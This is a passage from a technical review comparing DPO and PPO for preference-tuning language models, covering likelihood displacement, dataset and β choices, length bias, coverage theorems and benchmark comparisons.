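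The same thing happened in a realistic safety task. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer each prompt in a set of unsafe prompts twice, marked refusals as better than compliance, and ran DPO on the pairs. The model's refusal rate on those prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For Gemma-2B-IT it fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and both models did similarly badly on held-out prompts. The models already refused often before DPO, so in over 70% of the pairs the chosen and rejected answers were both refusals. Lowering the probability of the rejected refusal made refusals in general less likely.

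To find the harmful pairs in advance, the team derived a similarity score from the model's internal vectors. It adds up the vectors over each answer's tokens, takes the inner product of the two sums, and subtracts the squared length of the chosen answer's sum. On subsets of UltraFeedback, a higher score was associated with a larger fall in the chosen answers' likelihood, and on the lowest-scoring subsets that likelihood rose. Simple overlap in wording didn't predict the fall. When the team kept only the 5% of safety pairs with the lowest scores, adjusted for answer length, DPO raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it.

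In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trace part of the problem to the rejected answer. The loss can approach its minimum if the rejected answer's probability goes to zero, whatever happens to the chosen answer's. The push toward zero also strengthens as that probability falls, because a logarithm is steeper at smaller values. When they trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback, the log-probabilities of both answers fell, and the rejected answer's fell faster. That is far more passes than anyone would use in practice, so the result shows the direction of the effect but not its size in a normal run.

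*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists several other explanations, including limited model capacity and the influence of the initial SFT model. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes a "squeezing effect", in which DPO lowers the probability of every answer except the one that was already most likely. It also reports an argument that some fall in the probability of chosen answers is unavoidable. If SFT has already taught the reference model to produce answers like the chosen ones, then the chosen answers are typical samples from that model. The average log-ratio over such samples equals a KL divergence with a minus sign, so it can't be above zero. Any change from the reference model therefore lowers the average.

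So a fall in the likelihood of the chosen answers is a warning sign but doesn't prove that the run has failed. Razin and colleagues think the effect is often benign in general instruction following, where DPO has a good record. The likelihood can also fall from an earlier peak and still end above its starting level. In a model that handles images and text, *ACPO* (2026) found that the chosen answers' implicit reward rose early in DPO training and then declined to about +2, when they were still likelier than under the reference model. The risk of harm is greater where few answers are acceptable, as with refusals and mathematics. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* cites four earlier studies in which DPO tended to reduce performance on maths and reasoning.

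The most common fix is to add an SFT term to the loss, which directly raises the likelihood of the chosen answer. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, this prevented the drop in refusals, although filtering the preference pairs raised refusal rates further. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) used DPO with an SFT term, and the likelihood of the chosen answers largely held up. But the term's weight is hard to set. Cho and colleagues point out that with β at 0.1 and an SFT weight of 1, the SFT term pushes up the chosen answer at least ten times as strongly as DPO does, so training becomes mostly imitation.

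Two other repairs change the comparison itself. DPO-Positive (DPOP) adds a penalty whenever the chosen answer becomes less likely than under the reference model. Cho and colleagues' Bounded DPO limits how much the loss can gain from suppressing the rejected answer. They compared all four versions on IFEval, the test of explicit instructions:

| Training | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
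| SFT only | 23.03 | not reported |
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 25.95 | 73.53 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.46 | 72.46 |
| Bounded DPO | 27.15 | 74.28 |

Plain DPO improved on SFT at the smaller size, and the best repair added less than two points at either size. Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller differences could be noise.

### The starting model and the pairs

DPO's derivation treats the reference model as the source of the answers in the data, but the answers in public datasets usually come from elsewhere. Rafailov and colleagues recommend using the SFT model that produced the pairs as the reference model or, if it isn't available, running SFT on the chosen answers first and using the resulting model.

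Xu and colleagues showed how much this step can matter. They started with Llama-2-7B after SFT on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and ran DPO on SafeRLHF, a dataset of answer pairs labeled separately for safety and helpfulness. They treated the more helpful answer as the preferred one if both were safe, and the safer answer otherwise. The helpfulness score is relative to a model that the dataset's creators released.

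| Training | Safe answers (%) | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Alpaca | 41.6 | −2.62 |
| DPO from that model | 55.4 | −4.19 |
| DPO after further SFT on SafeRLHF's safe answers | 71.8 | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs in which both answers are unsafe | 80.8 | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs in which both answers are safe | 95.8 | −2.86 |
| PPO from the Alpaca model | 99.5 | 1.69 |

The extra SFT step added 16 points of safety and made the model more helpful. Removing the pairs with two unsafe answers improved both again, which makes sense because the "chosen" answer in those pairs was only the less harmful of two bad ones. Removing the pairs with two safe answers, which held all the labels for helpfulness, then added another 15 points of safety but made the model much less helpful.

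In their main comparison with PPO, Xu and colleagues use the 95.8% version of DPO, which makes DPO look safe but unhelpful. The version before it was more helpful than the PPO model in the table, though much less safe. PPO still did better when both methods started from the model with the extra SFT step, reaching 99.6% safety and a helpfulness score of 4.47. Xu and colleagues also closed the safety gap by repeating DPO on newly generated answers, but this didn't restore helpfulness.

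### Which datasets work

Ivison and colleagues ran DPO on Tülu 2 13B with 14 preference datasets, counting two ways of scoring UltraFeedback as separate datasets. Half of them appear below, with scores out of 100:

| Dataset | Pairs | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following | Average over all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | 56.6 | 91.8 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| UltraFeedback, average of scores for separate qualities | 60,908 | 69.3 | 91.9 | 52.8 | 61.0 |
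| UltraFeedback, one overall score | 60,908 | 67.6 | 92.1 | 51.1 | 60.3 |
| Nectar | 180,099 | 68.2 | 93.1 | 47.8 | 59.2 |
| Anthropic's dialogue data | 158,530 | 65.6 | 93.1 | 45.4 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer | 9,270 | 60.3 | 92.5 | 45.2 | 58.0 |
| StackExchange votes | 500,000 | 67.4 | 92.6 | 44.6 | 57.8 |
| Chatbot Arena (2024) | 34,269 | 56.7 | 58.1 | 50.7 | 51.5 |

Dataset size made little difference, and training on HelpSteer worked nearly as well as training on a dataset 17 times as large. HelpSteer and UltraFeedback both rate answers on separate qualities, such as helpfulness and accuracy, and then combine the ratings. On UltraFeedback, the combined ratings worked slightly better than a single overall score. None of the datasets changed scores for factual knowledge by more than a point.

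Chatbot Arena collects votes from the public comparing two chatbots. Training on its 2024 votes improved instruction following by 6.5 points but cut the safety score by more than 33 points. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the volunteers tend to prefer more toxic answers. DPO reproduced that preference, so anyone using such data for a public product would need to add safety pairs or filter the votes.

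### Better chosen answers or wider gaps

Comparing datasets can't separate the effect of the answers' quality from the effect of the difference between the answers in each pair. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) controlled both. They used a reward model to sort five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt into tiers, from best to worst, then used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model on pairs from different combinations of tiers. Their main measure was AlpacaEval 2's length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers.

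| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Length-controlled win rate (%) | TruthfulQA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | None | 12.7 | 46.8 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 56.1 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 58.0 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 61.3 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 62.2 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 | 58.6 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 59.4 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 58.7 |

Lowering the quality of the chosen answer from best to low reduced the win rate by 10.7 points. Raising the quality of the rejected answer from worst to high also narrowed the gap between the two, but reduced the win rate by 2.9 points. In a further test, improving the chosen answers while keeping the gap in reward score roughly constant added 7.1 to 8.7 points, compared with only 0.8 to 1.4 points from widening the gap with the same chosen answers.

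Imitating good answers achieves much of DPO's gain here. Further SFT on only the best answers reached an AlpacaEval win rate of 35.8%, close to the 36.5% of the best DPO run. But training on the rejected answers also helps in ways that AlpacaEval barely measures, since that DPO run scored higher on all four other tests, by five points on TruthfulQA and about three each on general knowledge and IFEval.

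These results and Ivison and colleagues' conclusion that correct labels matter more than the quality of the answers can both hold, because the two studies varied different things. Pan and colleagues used one labeller throughout and changed the answers it ranked. For a fixed set of answers, better labels work partly by putting better answers in the chosen position. A developer with a fixed budget would do well to spend it first on a few excellent answers per prompt, then on careful ranking, and last on finding especially bad answers to reject.

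The source of rejected answers can still matter for specialised tasks. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) used DPO to imitate how individual Amazon customers write book reviews. Using other customers' real reviews as the rejected answers gave a word-overlap score of 0.360, compared with 0.332 when a language model wrote them. A plausible reason is that other customers' reviews differ from the chosen ones mainly in personal style, while a model's reviews also sound artificial.

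You can't tell from the quality gap between two answers whether the pair is at risk of likelihood displacement. Razin and colleagues' score for this risk measures how similarly the model represents the two answers, and two refusals can differ a good deal in quality but still have similar representations.

### β, epochs and over-optimisation

According to Pan and colleagues, developers often set β between 0.03 and 0.1. For the chosen answer to have an 88% chance of being preferred, its implicit reward must exceed the rejected answer's by two points. That takes a log-ratio gap of 20 when β is 0.1 and 200 when β is 0.01, so the policy has to move much further from the reference model when β is smaller.

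Training doesn't stop at 88% either. Most pairs appear in the data with a single label, so the loss always falls a little more when the gap widens. Repeated passes over the data, or epochs, keep pushing. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs of Reddit summaries with β at 0.01. GPT-4 then compared the result with the starting model on 512 held-out posts:

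| Epochs | DPO win rate over the starting model (%) | SquaredPO win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8 | 50.8 |
| 2 | 45.0 | 50.6 |
| 4 | 34.7 | 51.0 |

This is over-optimisation without a reward model. The policy kept fitting the stored preferences while its summaries got worse. SquaredPO, the team's alternative, tightens the penalty on an answer as its probability falls, and avoided the decline. But neither method improved much on the starting model at any point, so a model that Meta had already tuned may have had little to learn from these pairs. The low β probably also made the decline steeper than it would have been at the usual settings.

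In this experiment, 99.63% of the chosen answers that lost probability in the first epoch lost more in each of the next three. The training loss alone would not have shown this decline. To catch it, developers can track the chosen and rejected log-ratios separately, and judge newly generated answers to held-out prompts after each epoch. Generating these answers takes time, but far less than generating answers at every step, as PPO does.

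Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) addresses the endless widening of the log-ratio gap. It replaces DPO's loss with a squared error that is smallest when the gap equals 1/(2β), so it penalises larger gaps as well as smaller ones. With β at 0.1 the target is 5, which is the gap for both policies in the worked example, so IPO would give A and B a loss of zero. IPO fixes overfitting, but Razin and colleagues still observed likelihood displacement under it.

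DPO can also make a model worse on prompts that the reference model already handles well. In *Explicit Preference Optimization*, Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) prove that if DPO or IPO improves the policy where the reference model is weak, it must also move the policy away from the ideal where the reference model had already reached it. The ideal policy here gives answers in proportion to how much people like them. Under both methods, the policy starts out identical to the reference model on every prompt, and with almost any set of labels, moving it lowers the training loss. PPO's target has the same property in principle, because the best policy under the shared objective differs from the reference model wherever rewards differ. Held-out tests would reveal this kind of loss if they included prompts on which the reference model is strong.

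### Length bias

The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so long answers can have larger log-ratios. If each token becomes 1% more likely than under the reference model, the log-ratio is about 2 for a 200-token answer and about 4 for a 400-token one, so the longer answer gets twice the implicit reward. If annotators also tend to choose the longer answer, training can reduce the loss by making the policy wordier, whether or not the extra words are useful.

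Length bias has become its own line of research within the DPO literature (Liu, Fang and colleagues, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, 2025). It also distorts comparisons between methods. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) tested three versions of a modified DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Raw win rates ran from 40.1% to 47.6%, and the version with the highest rate wrote the longest answers. Controlling for length narrowed the range by about a third, to 41.4–46.4%. The correction can also raise a score. Pipano and colleagues' DPO model, trained for one epoch on short Reddit summaries, had an AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 24.8% before the correction and 29.6% after it.

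Length also affects likelihood displacement. In the pairs that Razin and colleagues' score rated most harmful, before any adjustment for length, the rejected answer was often longer than the chosen one. Removing all of those pairs to prevent displacement would leave mostly pairs with a longer chosen answer, which would encourage wordiness, so they adjusted the score for length before filtering.

SimPO corrects for answer length by scoring each answer on its average log-probability per token instead of the sum. It also drops the reference model, which saves memory, and requires the chosen answer to score higher than the rejected one by a fixed margin.

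### Do the variants beat plain DPO?

Other variants use different data or fewer training stages. KTO learns from single answers marked good or bad, which suits developers who have users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings but no paired comparisons. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) describes ORPO as combining SFT and preference training in one stage.

Papers that introduce a variant usually report that it beats DPO, but independent comparisons are less favourable. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared plain DPO with 19 variants on a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, using grade-school maths problems and five runs of each method. None was significantly better than DPO after correction for the number of comparisons. ORPO came closest, scoring 53.9% to DPO's 49.8%, but with only five runs each, the test could easily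 miss a real gain of that size. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* also found no consistent improvement from IPO, KTO or ORPO on Amazon reviews.

SimPO was the only variant that differed significantly from DPO in Li's test, scoring worse, at 38.2%. On a 7-billion-parameter model, SimPO scored higher than DPO, 85.8% to 83.9%. Li's use of a β of 0.1 throughout may explain part of SimPO's poor result. Because SimPO averages over tokens, a β that small makes reward differences tiny compared with the required margin of 0.5.

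## Why the same data can give different models

Poor settings explain some of the differences between PPO and DPO models, but the two methods can produce different models from the same preference pairs even when both are run flawlessly.

In theory, DPO and PPO have the same optimum if there are unlimited comparisons covering every possible answer, the reward model can represent the true reward, and the policy can represent the best policy for that reward. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* for prompts from a fixed source. The reward model recovers the true scores, apart from a constant for each prompt that doesn't affect which policy is best. The best policy for those scores is the π\* of the previous section, which also minimises the DPO loss.

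If any one of these conditions fails, DPO and PPO can produce different models. The theorems below describe how. They all concern new answers to familiar kinds of prompt, not generalisation to new kinds of prompt.

### An answer missing from the data

Xu and colleagues consider a single prompt with three possible answers. The data contain one comparison, in which answer 1 beats answer 2. The reference model gives each of those answers half the time and never gives answer 3.

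| Policy | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO's policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Let *a* and *b* be the policy's probabilities for answers 1 and 2. The reference probabilities cancel, so the DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \log\Big(1 + \big(\tfrac{b}{a}\big)^{\beta}\Big)$$

Suppose annotators preferred answer 1 to answer 2 and never saw answer 3. The DPO loss falls to zero whenever the policy has no chance of giving answer 2 and some chance of giving answer 1. A policy that gives answer 3 nine times out of ten and answer 1 the rest of the time therefore has the same loss as one that always gives answer 1.

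PPO can't reach that policy. Its optimum multiplies each reference probability by exp(*r*/β), so an answer with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero. In Xu and colleagues' conference slides, the reward model mistakenly gives answer 3 a score of 10, against 1 and 0 for the others. PPO still never gives answer 3, because the KL penalty for doing so would be infinite. The 1 in PPO's row is a limiting case, however. With scores of 1 and 0 and β at 0.5, PPO's optimum would give answer 1 about 88% of the time.

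Xu and colleagues conclude from this that, in general, every policy PPO can find also minimises the DPO loss, but DPO can find some policies that PPO can't. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that the two methods have the same set of optima however little the data cover, but it assumes that the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same rewards. That assumption fails in the three-answer example, where a policy that gives answer 3 has no finite implicit reward. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey, notes that the implicit reward is undefined wherever the reference probability is zero. The apparent conflict disappears if the reference model gives every answer some probability, though the two methods can still pick different policies from the shared set. Both theorems are about which answers a policy gives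 to the prompts it trains on.

The three-answer example shows what the DPO loss permits, which may differ from what training produces. Xu and colleagues therefore trained small networks on an artificial task with eight prompts and eight answers, where the data covered only some of the pairs. DPO raised the probability of one answer outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also scored some answers outside the data too high, but PPO kept them unlikely and learned the best answer to each prompt.

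Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, object that the three-answer example needs an extreme error in the implicit reward. It also needs annotators who never disagree, which under Bradley–Terry means an unlimited difference in reward. They prove that DPO can fail without either. In their version, the implicit rewards of answers 1 and 2 are too low by the same small amount. If that amount is 0.05 and β is 0.5, each of the two gets e<sup>−0.1</sup>, or about 90.5%, of its ideal probability, and the missing 9.5% goes to answer 3. The difference between their implicit rewards is still correct, so more comparisons between answers 1 and 2 would never reveal the error.

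This policy scores negative infinity under the shared objective, because the reference model never gives answer 3. With a more realistic reference model, the penalty would be finite. If the reference model gave answer 3 once in a million times, the policy's 9.5% probability of giving it would add about 1.1 to the KL divergence, which would lower the objective by the equivalent of roughly half a point of reward.

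### When PPO favours the missing answer

A language model gives every text some probability, however small, so PPO's protection is never absolute. Suppose the reference probabilities are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, and the learned rewards are 1, 0 and a mistaken 3. With β at 0.5, the weights of the three answers in PPO's optimum are

$$0.495\,e^{2} \approx 3.66, \qquad 0.495\,e^{0} \approx 0.50, \qquad 0.01\,e^{6} \approx 4.03$$

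Dividing by their total gives answer 3 about 49%, more than either of the others. The outcome depends heavily on β:

| β | Answer 1 (%) | Answer 2 (%) | Answer 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.9 | 24.2 | 9.8 |
| 0.5 | 44.7 | 6.0 | 49.3 |
| 0.25 | 1.6 | under 0.1 | 98.3 |

This is reward over-optimisation in miniature. PPO has done its job perfectly, and the fault lies in a score that no comparison ever checked.

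DPO has the same problem. As long as answer 1 stays 7.4 times as likely as answer 2, the loss is the same whether answer 3 has a probability of 1%, 49% or 90%. A reward model, however, gives answer 3 an explicit score, which developers can inspect or limit before the policy trains on it. Capping the scores at 1 in this example would cut answer 3's probability from 49% to 1.7%. In DPO, that probability is a by-product of training on the other two answers, and there is no separate score to cap.

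### How much coverage each method needs

Song and colleagues turn these examples into general conditions. For DPO, they require global coverage, which means that there is a number *C* such that

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C \quad \text{for every policy } \pi, \text{ prompt } x \text{ and answer } y$$

They assume that the answers in the preference data come from the reference model. If ε is the mean squared error of the implicit reward on such answers, then DPO's policy falls short of the best one by at most a constant times *C*√ε. Without a finite *C*, there is no guarantee. They prove that IPO, the DPO variant with a squared-error loss, fails in the same way.

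The condition is very demanding because it must hold even for a policy that always gives the reference model's least likely answer. *C* therefore has to be at least 1 divided by that answer's probability under the reference model. For answers of a few hundred tokens, *C* is so large that the guarantee has no practical value.

PPO needs coverage only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. If every learned reward lies between −*R* and *R*, PPO's policy stays within a KL divergence of 2*R*/β. Its guarantee then has the same form as DPO's, but with a constant that is never larger than *C* and may be much smaller. Developers can keep rewards in this range by clipping or normalising them, which is standard practice. Song and colleagues acknowledge that PPO can fail as badly as DPO if the rewards have no limit.

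How much this protects the policy depends on β. With rewards between −1 and 1, the formula for the best policy implies that an answer can become at most e<sup>2/β</sup> times as likely as under the reference model. This limit is about 55 when β is 0.5 and about 485 million when β is 0.1. The theorem still favours PPO at the settings developers commonly use, but the limit is too loose to rule out many mistakes.

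The theorem requires PPO's data to cover more than the best policy, and Song and colleagues conjecture that covering the best policy alone would not be enough. Raheja and Pochhi understate this requirement when they summarise the result as PPO needing coverage only of the best policy.

These guarantees hold only on average over prompts from the same source as the training prompts. A policy trained on forum posts could stay close to the reference model on those and move far from it on news articles without violating the guarantees.

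Song and colleagues also tested a hybrid that adds a KL penalty to DPO, computed on the policy's own unlabelled answers. On forum-post summaries, the hybrid raised the win rate of a 2.8-billion-parameter model from 44.4% to 50.5%. This was still below published PPO results, so they suggest that coverage may not fully explain the difference between DPO and PPO.

### When favouring an unseen answer is right

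Moving probability to answers outside the data isn't always a mistake. Suppose that three answers to the onion question contain no useful tips, one tip and two tips, and that each tip is worth one point. The reference model gives each answer a third of the time, and the data compare only the first two. Suppose also that the policy can adjust only how strongly it favours tips. With β at 1, training to convergence gives these probabilities:

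| Answer | In the data? | Before DPO (%) | After DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tips | Yes, rejected | 33 | 9 |
| One tip | Yes, chosen | 33 | 24 |
| Two tips | No | 33 | 67 |

The chosen answer becomes less likely, as in the likelihood displacement described in the previous section, but the policy has improved. It has learned from the comparison that tips are good, and that lesson also applies to the answer that was not in the comparison data.

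Song and colleagues simulated the same effect with 100 answers described by 16 features. The data covered only 50 of the answers and left out the best one. Both DPO and an online method made the best answer more likely and the chosen answers in the data less likely. When the researchers removed the shared features, so that learning about one answer gave no information about the others, DPO still raised the average probability of unseen answers, including bad ones.

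Whether DPO benefits from unseen answers therefore depends on what they share with the seen ones. If a third tip in the onion answer were dangerous, the same training would still make that answer more likely. A reward model that learned only to count tips would also give it a higher score.

### When a model can't represent the best solution

DPO and PPO can produce different models even with unlimited, complete data, because the models have limits. Shi and colleagues work out which method does better in each case. They assume the reinforcement learning stage always finds the best policy available, so their results describe PPO at its best. They judge each policy by the objective both methods share, using the true reward.

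| Can the reward model represent the true reward? | Can the policy model represent the best policy? | Result with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both methods reach the best policy |
| Yes | No | PPO does at least as well as DPO, and sometimes better |
| No | Yes | DPO does at least as well as PPO, and sometimes better |
| No | No | Either can win, but they tie if both models have the same limits |

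One of their constructions shows how PPO can outperform DPO. Answers A and B are each worth 12 points, and C is worth nothing. The reference model gives each answer a third of the time, and β is 1. Ideally, the policy would give A and B half the time each and almost never give C. But suppose the policy has only one adjustable setting, which makes A more likely and B less likely or the reverse, while C's probability always stays between theirs.

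PPO pushes the setting to its limit in one direction, because that makes C rarer. At the limit Shi and colleagues chose, the policy gives A 87% of the time, C 12% and B 2%. DPO leaves the setting in the middle, because comparisons of A with C push it towards A, comparisons of B with C push it equally hard towards B, and A and B tie. Its policy therefore still gives C a third of the time. On the shared objective, PPO's policy scores about 9.9 points and DPO's scores 8. Online DPO, which trains on labelled pairs drawn from the current policy, also stays in the middle.

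DPO does better if the reward model has this restriction and the policy doesn't. The best reward model possible under the restriction gives all three answers the same score, so PPO gets no signal to change the policy, while DPO reaches the ideal policy directly from the comparisons.

If both models have the same restriction, PPO and DPO give the same policy, but online DPO can do better than both. Shi and colleagues show this with three answers whose true rewards are 24, 12 and 0. Solving their equations shows that PPO and ordinary DPO give the best answer, A, about 59% of the time, because comparisons between the other two, B and C, limit the setting. As online DPO makes A more common, it draws fewer of those comparisons, and it ends up giving A 87% of the time. The new pairs are still labelled using the true preferences, so this advantage requires new labels as well as new answers.

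When the reward model and the policy have different limits, their relative flexibility doesn't by itself determine whether PPO or DPO gives the better policy. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which the reward model can express everything the policy can and more, yet PPO produces a worse policy than DPO because the more accurate reward leads it to push a badly restricted policy too far.

Experiments on GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model from 2019, tested the main cases. Freezing half of the model's layers restricted the policy, and training only the last block and output layer restricted the reward model. The two-stage method did better with a restricted policy and the true reward, while online DPO did better with a restricted reward model. When both were restricted, the two-stage method did worse, probably because its reward model was weaker than its policy. The experiments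 used a simpler regression loss instead of PPO, so they support the reasoning about model limits but don't test how PPO behaves.

These proofs all either omit the prompt or average over a fixed source of prompts. They explain why a policy may choose bad answers to a familiar prompt, but don't predict which method will do better on a new kind of prompt.

### Learning from limited data

With limited data, DPO can do worse than PPO even if the reward model and the policy can both represent the right solution. This is because a reward model scores finished answers, while a policy has to choose one token at a time. To choose the first token well, the policy has to account for everything that could follow it. Its target therefore combines the reward with the reference model's probabilities, so a simple reward can become a complicated target.

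Shi and colleagues prove this for answers of two tokens. Each token has *d* features, but only *k* of the first token's features affect the reward. From *n* comparisons, the error of the learned rewards shrinks at these rates, leaving out constants:

$$\text{reward model: } \frac{k \log d}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{DPO: } \frac{d}{n}$$

With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, *k* log *d* is about 69, so the reward model would need roughly a fourteenth as many comparisons as DPO for the same error. Because the proof again does not include prompts, this result concerns how well each method ranks answers to a familiar prompt.

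However, the reward model reaches the faster rate only by searching for the few features that matter, which is impractical when there are many features. A practical version of the search guarantees an error of at most about √(*k* log *d*/*n*), which shrinks more slowly as data accumulate. The proof that DPO can't beat *d*/*n* applies only when *n* is around *d*² or more, and with that much data the practical guarantee is weaker than *d*/*n*. So the theorem establishes DPO's disadvantage only against the impractical search, and ordinary reward model training uses neither version.

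Shi and colleagues also trained GPT-2 Large both ways on 1,000 to 9,000 safety comparisons. The separate reward model did better than DPO's implicit reward when data were scarce. This fits the theory but doesn't show that sparse features were the cause.

### Easier to judge than to write

In experiments by Swamy and colleagues, training a reward model on preference pairs and then using it to train the policy gave a better policy than training directly on the pairs. This is puzzling because the reward model can't contain more information about human preferences than the pairs themselves, and using it to label new answers doesn't add any.

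In one experiment, researchers trained Pythia models to summarise forum posts in two ways, using DPO as the optimiser in both so that PPO's peculiarities couldn't affect the result. In the first, they ran DPO on the stored preference pairs. In the second, they trained a reward model on the same pairs, used it to score 25 new summaries of each post, and ran DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring summaries. The second method's win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, was 10 to 12 percentage points higher.

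Their explanation is that a good summary is easier to recognise than to write. They give the related example of a maze, where checking that a route reaches the goal without crossing a wall is easier than working out which way to turn at every junction. If the rule for judging is simple, a reward model can learn it from fewer examples. The second stage is then limited to policies that are best for some simple reward, instead of every policy the network could represent.

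A theorem supports part of this. If DPO-style training were restricted to policies that are best for simple rewards, it would find the same policy as the two-stage route, provided that the second stage finds the best policy for the learned reward. Nobody has a direct way to impose that restriction, so training a reward model first is a practical substitute. Like the equivalence theorem, this one concerns the choice among answers to a fixed set of prompts. It also doesn't prove that real reward models are simple, which has to be tested experimentally.

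Several of their results fit the explanation:

- A reward model much smaller than the policy was almost as good at picking the best of several summaries as one of the same size, and a much larger one was no better. This suggests that judging summaries doesn't take a large model.
- When the task was to write a summary of only two words, which should be about as easy to write as to judge, a round of training on fresh answers added at most about one point to DPO's win rate.
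- When the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a summary that a person had written, the extra round brought no improvement. A judge would need to know the human summary, and anyone who knew it could simply copy it.

The last two tests are less decisive than they look, because each changed more than the difficulty of judging. Two-word summaries leave little room for any method to improve. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model did not have access to the human summary, so its scores may have been inaccurate, and almost any theory would predict poor results from an inaccurate reward model.

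Swamy and colleagues also tested a rival explanation, that extra samples make the optimisation easier even if they add no information. Nearly tripling the number of prompts used to generate fresh answers barely changed the win rate, which counts against this explanation. Shi and colleagues cite recent work that offers other possible explanations, based on learning dynamics or geometry, for why DPO's implicit reward is a poor substitute for a reward model.

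Swamy and colleagues call some of their tests out-of-distribution because the answers came from a different policy than the answers in the preference data, but the prompts were still forum posts.

If their explanation is right, the gap should also close once there are enough comparisons to learn both how to recognise a good summary and how to write one. Using larger fractions of the dataset didn't narrow the gap, which they take to mean that summarisation needs far more data than the training set contains.

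## Results on dialogue, reasoning, code and safety

When researchers have tuned both methods and tested them on tasks like those in the training data, PPO has usually outperformed DPO. Its lead ranges from less than a point on broad sets of benchmarks to 22 points in competitive programming. However, DPO did better in the earliest comparison and still does better on some measures. Much of the disagreement is due to differences in how much effort went into each method, which data each one used and who judged the outputs.

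### DPO's first results

The Stanford researchers who introduced DPO in 2023 tested it on film reviews, forum-post summaries and dialogue, but they carefully tuned PPO only for the film reviews.

In that test, GPT-2 Large had to continue the first few words of a review in a positive way. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, so the team could measure how much reward each policy earned at a given KL divergence from the reference model. They normalised PPO's rewards, tuned its settings and ran it at four KL targets, and they ran DPO at four values of β. DPO earned more reward at every KL divergence, even when PPO trained on the classifier's own scores, so the result wasn't due to a poor reward model. The test is narrow, however, because the model was small and a policy can make a review positive by choosing a few cheerful words.

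For the summaries, both methods started from the same SFT version of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's 57% of the time, with each method at its best sampling temperature (which controls how random the answers are). At high temperatures, PPO's performance could drop to the level of the original GPT-J, while DPO's declined much less. The team barely tuned DPO's β, so DPO might have done better still, but they also describe no search over PPO's training settings for this task.

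In direct comparisons of DPO and PPO summaries, people preferred DPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4's choices depended on its instructions. It chose DPO's summary 54% of the time when asked to judge both concision and coverage of the most important points, but only 47% when asked about coverage alone, which put PPO ahead. People agreed with each other on only 65% of these pairs, so a lead of a few points is hard to trust.

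The dialogue test in the original DPO paper lacked a usable PPO baseline. The researchers tried a third-party PPO model trained on Anthropic's dialogue data, but couldn't find a prompt or temperature at which it beat the base version of Pythia-2.8B. As a stand-in, they sampled 128 answers from a fine-tuned model for each prompt and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. DPO matched or beat this method. That is good evidence that DPO works on dialogue, but it doesn't show how DPO compares with a well-trained PPO model.

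### Dialogue with a tuned PPO

Xu and colleagues supplied such a run in 2024, training Llama-2-7B on the same dialogue data with the PPO techniques described earlier. They also tested iterative DPO, which repeats DPO in rounds on newly generated answers that a reward model has labelled. GPT-4 compared answers to 100 test queries. It saw each pair twice, in both orders, and a split verdict counted as a tie. Human raters made the same comparisons:

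| Comparison | Judge | PPO wins (%) | Ties (%) | PPO loses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO against DPO | GPT-4 | 42 | 28 | 30 |
| PPO against DPO | People | 45 | 26 | 29 |
| PPO against iterative DPO | GPT-4 | 36 | 36 | 28 |
| PPO against iterative DPO | People | 38 | 29 | 33 |

A hundred queries is a small sample. GPT-4 picked a winner between PPO and DPO on 72 of them, splitting 42 to 30, and a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in five if the two methods were equally good. Human judges favored the same method, which adds some support, although they agreed with GPT-4 on only 60% of the comparisons. The gap nearly disappears when each method is compared with the dataset's chosen answers, which PPO beat 57% of the time and DPO 55%.

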